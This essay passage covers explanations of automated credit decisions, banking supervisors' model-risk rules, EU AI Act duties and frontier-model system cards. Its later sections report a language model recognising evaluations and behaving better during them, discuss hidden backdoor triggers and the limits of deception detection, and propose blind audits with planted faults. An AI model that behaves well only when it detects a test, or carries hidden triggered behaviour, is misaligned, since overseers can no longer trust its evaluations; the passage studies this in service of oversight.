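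The invented bank faces the same trade-off. If it told applicants to aim for 65 points instead of 60, this applicant would need €37,500. She would then score 61.25 under the new formula and get her loan. But if the formula never changed, she would have aimed for €2,500 more than she needed.

The bank could instead promise to judge her by the old formula if she reapplies within a year. This would protect her from the update, but the bank would have to lend to some people its newer model rates as too risky. If it won't do that, it should at least date the explanation and warn her that the rules may change.

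### What lay people make of these explanations

People seem to like counterfactual explanations more than their effect on understanding justifies. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), Warren, Keane and Byrne showed 127 volunteers the predictions of a simple app that judged whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. Some saw counterfactual explanations, some saw explanations that named a cause, and a control group saw neither. The volunteers then tried to predict the app's decisions.

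Volunteers who saw counterfactual explanations predicted the decisions more accurately than the control group, but no more accurately than those who saw causal explanations. They were still more satisfied with their explanations, and trusted them more, than the causal group. Volunteers also understood explanations about categories, such as whether someone had eaten, more easily than those about quantities, such as body weight. This is a problem for lenders, whose decisions depend on quantities such as income and debt.

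A more realistic counterfactual explanation is not always easier to learn from. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, had novices play a game in which they chose plants to feed to aliens. After choosing, players saw a different choice that would have led to a better result. Some saw the smallest change that would have worked, and others saw one that resembled the data the model was trained on. Players who saw the smallest changes learned to feed the aliens better, though the two groups gave similar answers when asked about their experience.

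A small change probably makes it easier to see what the model responds to. So the letter that best explains the rule to a loan applicant could be a poor guide to what she should do next. But people playing a game about aliens can't use what they know about salaries and debts, so the result may not carry over to loan decisions.

Explanations can also affect whether a decision seems fair. In *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues asked people to imagine automated decisions, such as those about loans and insurance. They tried several kinds of explanation, including one that described which changes would have altered the outcome. The kind of explanation affected how fair a decision seemed mainly when participants saw several kinds. When they saw only one, differences between the scenarios obscured any effect. Real applicants normally get one letter,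 so changing the kind of explanation in it may do little to make a refusal seem fair. Even if it did, applicants would not necessarily be better able to spot a mistake.

None of these three experiments involved people contesting a decision about themselves. A refused applicant has more reason than a volunteer to read carefully, and she knows her own finances. But she may be upset or short of time, or assume that complaining is pointless. The experiments are therefore fair evidence about whether people can understand a counterfactual explanation, but weak evidence about whether they would act on it.

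### When a lawful explanation is no use

Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber, along with Górski, are among those who warned in 2026 that an explanation might satisfy the law and still be useless to the person who gets it. It is not hard to write one. The invented bank could send its applicant this letter:

> We used your income, your payment record and how long you have lived at your address. Higher income and a longer time at one address raise the score, and missed payments lower it. Your score was 50 and we lend at 60 or above. A higher income or a better payment record could have changed your result.

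The letter is concise, easy to understand and true. It identifies the data and describes the procedure, and a busy authority might well accept it. But it omits two facts the applicant needs: that her record shows one missed payment, without which she has no reason to suspect a mistake, and how much more income she would need.

It makes little sense for the bank to send her the logic of the decision and leave her data for a second request. She can ask for the data separately, since the CJEU treated the right to check one's data as distinct from the right to learn about the logic of a decision, although both are in the same article of the GDPR. But she would have to know to ask for both. Incorrect data is also much stronger evidence against a particular decision than an odd-looking counterfactual explanation, as Freiesleben and colleagues showed.

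A better defence of the law comes from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where the court held that the main purpose of the explanation is to let people respond to a decision and contest it effectively. The court also compared language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese versions stress that the information must be useful, while the English and German words can mean both intelligible and valuable. The court treated these meanings as complementary. On this reading, the letter above is probably unlawful, because it does so little to help the applicant contest the refusal.

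This answers the criticism in principle, but the company still writes the explanation, and it has an interest in avoiding disputes. An authority that reviews the letter will probably judge it by reading it, and a lawyer may find it clear even if the person it affects does not. American notices have a similar problem, since "income insufficient" can be specific and accurate but give the applicant little to act on.

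An explanation that is useless to one applicant may still help somebody acting for her. A debt adviser who sees fifty letters from the same bank could notice that it keeps citing missed payments its customers deny. This is a good reason to require explanations even if most people ignore them, but advisers can only find such patterns if the letters contain enough detail to compare.

A bank or an authority could settle much of the argument with an experiment. It could give volunteers a file about an invented person's finances and a letter refusing that person a loan. Half of the files would contain a wrong income or a false missed payment. Some volunteers would get the letter above, and others would get one that lists the data and the exact changes that would have led to approval. The researchers would count how many people disputed refusals based on incorrect files and how many disputed the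 others, because a letter that makes everybody complain doesn't help people notice errors. They could then ask each volunteer which of several plans would get the person a loan, including one that involves moving to another town.

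## Showing a regulator how a model works

A banking supervisor wants to know whether a bank should be using a model at all. A refused applicant wants to know why the model turned her down, but that explanation helps the supervisor only as a sample of the model's decisions. If the bank reports that the model refuses people for missed payments and not for where they live, the supervisor has to find out how the bank knows this, whether anyone outside the team that built the model has confirmed it, and how much damage the model could do if the claim is wrong.

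Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, distinguish local explanations, which identify the inputs behind one output, from global ones, which describe a model's general behaviour. They think customers mostly need local explanations, while regulators and the staff who validate models mostly need global ones. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published the paper, but the views are the researchers' own. Nobody Bhatt and colleagues interviewed reported deploying global explanations.

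Regulators define explainability differently. American agencies define it as how a system uses inputs to produce outputs. British banking supervisors mean the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. For the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, it means that the people affected can understand how the system reached its result. A bank that supplied a page of equations could meet the American definition but not the other two.

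### What banking supervisors ask for

Banks have used statistical models for decades, and supervisors expect them to manage "model risk", the chance that a faulty or misused model causes losses. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six sets of guidelines on this from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only a couple mention explainability by name, but all contain requirements that are hard to meet without it. Developers must document a model's assumptions, logic and limits. Validators who did not build the model must judge whether its design makes sense. Under many of the guidelines, directors are also expected to understand the model well enough to challenge the people who run it.

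The requirements become stricter as a model becomes riskier, and complexity counts towards the risk. Supervisors therefore demand the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain. This seems reasonable, since a formula with three weights needs little explanation, although Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call it somewhat ironic.

One existing rule may encourage banks to give explanations that are merely plausible. Banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need must get results that are "plausible and intuitive". Dutch supervisors have pointed out that an AI model's estimate of credit risk can look odd but turn out to be better than a traditional one. A bank that wants approval therefore has a reason to avoid the better model, or to choose an explanation method that makes it look ordinary.

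When a firm buys a model, the supplier may refuse to reveal how it works. The American and Japanese guidelines let banks adapt their validation in such cases. An American bank can rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis, which measures how outputs respond to changes in the inputs. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter and treats a bought model as unfit for use if the firm does not fully understand it.

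The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed about 100 British firms in 2026, and 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives some of the results. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms claimed to know these bought systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. If a regulator asks such a firm to explain a model, the firm may only be able to repeat what the supplier told it.

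### Tests and limits in place of an explanation

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors sometimes accept less explanation in return for other protections. A bank would first have to justify choosing a complex model, for instance by comparing it with simpler ones under very different conditions. The supervisor could allow the complex model if it was clearly and significantly better and fell only somewhat short of the normal standard of explainability.

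The bank would then have to test the outputs often for consistency, possibly with outside testers, and monitor them in use. It might also need stricter control of its data, more human oversight, and a circuit breaker that stops the model automatically in extreme conditions. Where errors could seriously harm customers or the bank, it would have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly.

For models that calculate capital, the money a bank must hold to absorb losses, the researchers suggest limiting the model to certain kinds of loan or setting a stricter output floor. A floor limits how far the model can reduce the capital requirement, so the supervisor knows the largest possible reduction without needing to understand the model. Roughly, if the standard formula requires €100 million and the bank's AI model calculates €60 million, the 72.5% floor in the international Basel III rules means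 the bank must hold at least €72.5 million. An 85% floor would raise that minimum to €85 million.

These are proposals, but Canada has adopted similar rules. *Guideline E-23*, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers every federally regulated bank and insurer. Under the guideline, how much explainability a model needs depends on its purpose, its autonomy, the legal requirements and its possible effect on customers. For "black box" models, OSFI expects institutions to consider alternative controls. Institutions can also restrict how they use a model, make its estimates more cautious, or set aside capital for possible losses.

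According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, OSFI's 2023 draft expected validators to make sure that the relevant people could understand a model. Under the final version, reviewers instead assess whether the level of explainability suits the model's intended use. Institutions had asked for more guidance on explainability, and OSFI added some for each stage of a model's life.

The guideline also lets an institution approve a model with known weaknesses if it has measures to compensate for them, or if the people responsible for the model justify using it anyway. The second condition looks weak because a bank could meet it with a well-written memo while doing nothing about the weaknesses, and a supervisor would have to read the memo critically to notice.

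OSFI requires institutions to record the owner, developer, reviewer and approver of every model with more than negligible risk, along with its data sources, approved uses, known limits and last review date. A supervisor can use these records to find out who is responsible for a model and whether the institution is using it for something nobody approved, but they do not explain the model's outputs.

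The Bank of England has not written separate rules for AI. In a letter to ministers on 1 April 2026, two of its deputy governors said the Bank takes the same approach to all technologies and that they were reviewing whether AI required further action (Breeden and Woods, 2026). The Bank's 2023 principles on model risk already include factors relevant to AI. In October 2025, its supervisors discussed explainability with the chief risk officers of some of the largest firms.

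At roundtables in late 2025, several participants from firms told the Bank of England (2026) that understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs was no longer a tenable goal for increasingly complex AI. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems can do. They may well be right about the difficulty, but they have an interest in saying so, because their firms would otherwise have to provide the explanations.

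The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a similar view among members from banks, technology companies and research. A working group on generative AI defined explainability by outcomes, namely whether people understand how the system makes decisions and whether it behaves as intended. The group's example relied on human review, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) and auditable records. These are good safeguards, but a system could have all of them without anyone knowing why it gave a particular answer. It would be clearer to describe these safeguards as evidence of safe behaviour than as explainability.

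The group's more useful recommendation was to test the whole system as well as each part. A product built on a language model usually has several connected parts, and a supplier can update one without the others. An explanation of the language model alone could be accurate and still miss a fault in the program that selects which documents the model reads.

Human review is also not a fully reliable safeguard. In user trials, people often follow a model's wrong advice even when they see an explanation. Consortium members noted that human review is not practical everywhere, and *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board consider overall accountability more important.

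Suppose the invented bank wants to replace its three-variable formula with a neural network that nobody can read. Its supervisor could do something with a report like this:

> The network decides on loans of up to €20,000. We tested it on pairs of borrowers approved in 2024, one who defaulted and one who repaid. It ranked the defaulter lower in 81% of pairs, compared with 74% for the old formula. For 2020, when many borrowers lost their jobs, the figures were 75% and 73%. We trained the network ten times with different seeds, and 94% of applicants got the same decision every time. Reviewers from outside the development team repeated these tests. They also found that the network approves 9% fewer tenants than the formula does, and we do not know why. Until we do, a loan officer will decide every case in which the network refuses a tenant whom the formula would approve. If defaults in any month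 exceed 4%, the formula will automatically replace the network.

The supervisor can check each of these claims without understanding the network. She may decide that an advantage of two points in a bad year does not justify losing a readable formula. The sentence about tenants is probably the most useful, because she learns from it where to look next.

### What the EU will ask of providers

The EU's AI Act turns some of these expectations into legal duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in credit scoring. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, summarise what providers, the companies that develop the systems, will have to supply:

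- Under Article 11 and Annex IV, technical documentation that covers the system's design, logic, parameters, performance and interpretability. This is mainly for the authorities.
- Under Articles 13 and 14, instructions for the organisations that use the system, which the Act calls deployers. These cover its purpose, capabilities and limits, how to interpret its outputs, and how people should oversee it.

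Deployers in turn owe explanations to the people affected, under Article 86.

The Digital Omnibus postponed the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Once the rules apply, the authorities will be able to demand a system's documentation and the data its provider used to train and test it. They will be able to demand the source code too, but only if they need it to assess the system and other checks have proved insufficient. What a model learns in training is not in its source code, so access to the data and the running system is more useful. With that access, an authority can repeat the provider's tests.

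Sovrano and colleagues also tried to work out which explanation methods would help with each duty. They collected 30 surveys that together covered more than 100 methods, and kept the ten methods that appeared in at least ten surveys. A legal scholar on the team then marked which properties each duty calls for, from a list that included leaving out irrelevant variables, covering all the relevant ones, staying stable between similar cases, resisting manipulation, and being short or detailed.

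The team rated every method on every property from 1 to 5. ChatGPT proposed the first ratings, and the researchers changed all of them after checking the literature. They gave a mandatory property a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. Each group of properties gets a score of

sum of (weight × rating) ÷ (5 × sum of weights)

and a method's total is the average over the groups. For technical documentation, SHAP scores (5 + 5 + 3) ÷ 15 = 0.87 on faithfulness, (4 + 4) ÷ 10 = 0.80 on robustness and 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60 on level of detail, which averages 0.76.

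Before scoring, the researchers excluded methods of the wrong type. LIME, for example, explains one output after the model has produced it, so it cannot document a whole system in advance. The table gives the three highest total scores for each duty. RuleSHAP produces a set of if-then rules with help from SHAP, and a partial dependence plot shows how the average output changes with one input variable.

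| Duty | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for authorities | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | Partial dependence plots, 0.70 |
| Instructions for deployers | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | Partial dependence plots, 0.65 |
| Explanation for the person affected | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |

Sovrano and colleagues recommend using SHAP or RuleSHAP as the main evidence and summarising the results as simpler rules. They also warn that a high score does not prove compliance.

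A small change in one rating would alter the ranking of methods for the documentation that authorities will read. If SHAP's rating for stability were 3 instead of 4, its total would fall to 0.72 and RuleSHAP would come first. A 3 would be easy to justify because most versions of SHAP use random samples. The researchers found that the rankings stayed the same when they changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they didn't vary the ratings in this check.

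SHAP's two perfect ratings are also questionable. One is for never missing an input variable that matters, but the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues shows that SHAP can give a share of zero to a variable the model responds to. The researchers do note that approximate versions of SHAP may be less faithful than exact ones.

Averaging can also hide a failure to meet a mandatory requirement. Anchors ranks second for explanations to affected people despite having the lowest possible rating for stability, which the researchers class as mandatory for that duty. Its brevity offsets the low rating in the formula, but a provider could hardly argue to an authority that meeting one legal requirement very well allows it to ignore another.

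The study is most useful for ruling methods out, because a method that explains only single cases cannot document a whole system, even if it scores well elsewhere. It is weak evidence for choosing between the leading methods. Sovrano and colleagues did not test whether any of them help officials judge systems better, and they say the next step is trials in real deployments.

Guidance on medical devices places less emphasis on a model's logic. In 2024, American, Canadian and British regulators published joint transparency principles for devices that use machine learning. The regulators want makers to communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, as well as its logic "when available". A maker that cannot explain its model still has to tell doctors how well it works and where it fails. These priorities seem sensible, given how little heatmaps helped clinicians against a biased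 model.

### From a laboratory's analysis to a system card

A bank can limit an opaque model to small loans. Such limits are harder to set for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, because people use them for almost anything. Much of what outsiders know about these models comes from system cards, documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model and what they found.

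Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how a finding about a model's internals can reach the public. During testing, the model sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a test. If it behaved well only because it had detected the test, the results would overstate how well it would behave in real use.

Anthropic's researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activity on test conversations earlier and later in training. Some of the features that had grown most seemed to respond to fake or suspicious situations. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test and ran tests again, the model misbehaved more often in some of them. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests had contributed to the model's good results, but that it was still better behaved than its predecessors.

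Orgad and colleagues count Anthropic's analysis of activations during a 2025 safety audit of Claude among the best examples of actionable interpretability. Readers can act on the Sonnet 4.5 finding by putting less weight on the system card's other test results. It is harder to tell what the finding changed inside Anthropic, which released the model.

The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that the same problem affects outside evaluators. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined early versions before release and found no severe misbehaviour. But the model mentioned the possibility of a test so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's aims without substantial further experiments. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of suspicion inside Opus 4.6 that its text often did not mention, so reading the text more closely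 would not have solved the problem.

An outsider who wanted to verify such a finding would need far more than the card. What she would need depends on the claim:

| Claim | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|
| The model rarely misbehaves in tests | The test prompts and ordinary access to the model |
| Internal features that respond to suspicious situations grew during training | Activations from earlier and later versions, and the sparse autoencoder |
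| Suppressing the recognition of tests causes more misbehaviour | The ability to alter the model's activity, and a comparison with unrelated alterations |
| The model will behave as well in real use | Evidence from real use, which no test can fully replace |

The comparison in the third row is necessary because altering a model's activity can disrupt its behaviour for reasons unrelated to tests. Suppose a model normally misbehaves in 5 of 1,000 test conversations. This rises to 45 when researchers suppress its recognition of tests, and to 30 when they alter unrelated internal features by the same amount. General disruption could therefore explain 25 of the 40 additional cases, and only the other 15 are evidence that recognising tests had prevented misbehaviour. An outsider should also be able to choose some of the test conversations, so that the developer cannot present only those with favourable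 results.

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, the regulator gets more information than the public. Developers sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its transparency chapter includes a form that lists the information developers need to share. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think the form is some help to banks that build on other companies' models.

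A separate chapter applies to the most capable models. Before releasing one, a signatory has to send the EU's AI Office a report that describes the model, the risks the company examined and why it considers them acceptable. It must also include random samples of inputs and outputs from the tests and any reports by independent evaluators. The samples let officials judge whether a test was realistic and whether the company scored the answers fairly.

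The code's examples of evaluation methods are mostly tests of behaviour, such as benchmarks and red-teaming, in which people try to make a model do harm. A developer can also submit findings about a model's internals to support its case, but an official who receives them may have no way to repeat the analysis.

### Whether regulators can rely on a model's internals yet

Orgad and colleagues doubt that behavioural tests can ever be enough. They ask whether anyone can credibly claim that a model is incapable of deception without understanding how it makes decisions, and whether anyone can find a backdoor by testing alone. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase in the prompt. They conclude that nobody can fully establish a model's goals without interpretability.

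Some arithmetic shows how much testing can establish. If a model passes *n* randomly chosen tests without a single failure, then with 95% confidence its failure rate is at most about

3 ÷ *n*

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. That may be acceptable for a tool that sorts customer complaints but not for one that can move money. More tests would lower that figure, but the calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. The tests don't resemble real use if the model has a backdoor whose trigger never comes up in them. If the model detects tests and behaves differently during them, running ten times as many would not help.

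Interpretability could help regulators most by checking these assumptions, as Anthropic tried to do with Sonnet 4.5. But the tools are unreliable. On AuditBench, simple prompting methods found more hidden behaviour than tools that read a model's internals. Neel Nanda, who has led interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that the field is unlikely to produce a dependable detector of deception. He expects other methods to fall short too, and would use interpretability as one safeguard among several.

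Outsiders also usually lack the weights and the expertise that most of these methods require. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that financial authorities will have to train their staff to assess firms' explanations, and that even models designed to be readable can be hard to follow. An authority would therefore often depend on the developer's own account of its model, which is weak evidence that the model works as it should, because the developer has a stake in the authority's judgment.

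Other researchers put access for outside evaluators first. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only send prompts to a model will miss faults they could find with its weights and documentation. With the weights, auditors can use the model's internal calculations to search for prompts that make it fail, or train a copy further to see whether dangerous abilities return. Both methods test behaviour, so evaluators can benefit from them without accepting any account of the model's reasoning.

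An outside evaluator with access to a model's internals could check the developer's claims about internal features. A regulator can secure this access without first settling the dispute over interpretability. Developers have good reasons to worry that outsiders could leak the weights or reveal trade secrets, but evaluators could run their experiments on the developer's computers and take away only the results.

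Interpretability findings currently give a regulator better grounds for doubting a safety claim than for accepting one. If a developer reports that its model misbehaved once it was prevented from recognizing tests, the regulator can reasonably ask for more realistic tests or a narrower release, even if the details of the analysis turn out to be wrong. But if the developer reports that it searched the model's internals for deception and found none, the regulator needs to know how often such a search finds deception that is there.

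A regulator could check how reliable a developer's interpretability tools are by having them tested. An independent laboratory could take 20 copies of a model, hide a fault in ten of them, and have the developer's team examine all 20 without knowing which ones had faults. If the team found eight of the faults and raised one false alarm, its next report of a clean result would deserve more trust than if it had found three. Planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise naturally, so the regulator should treat even eight out of ten as an optimistic figure.
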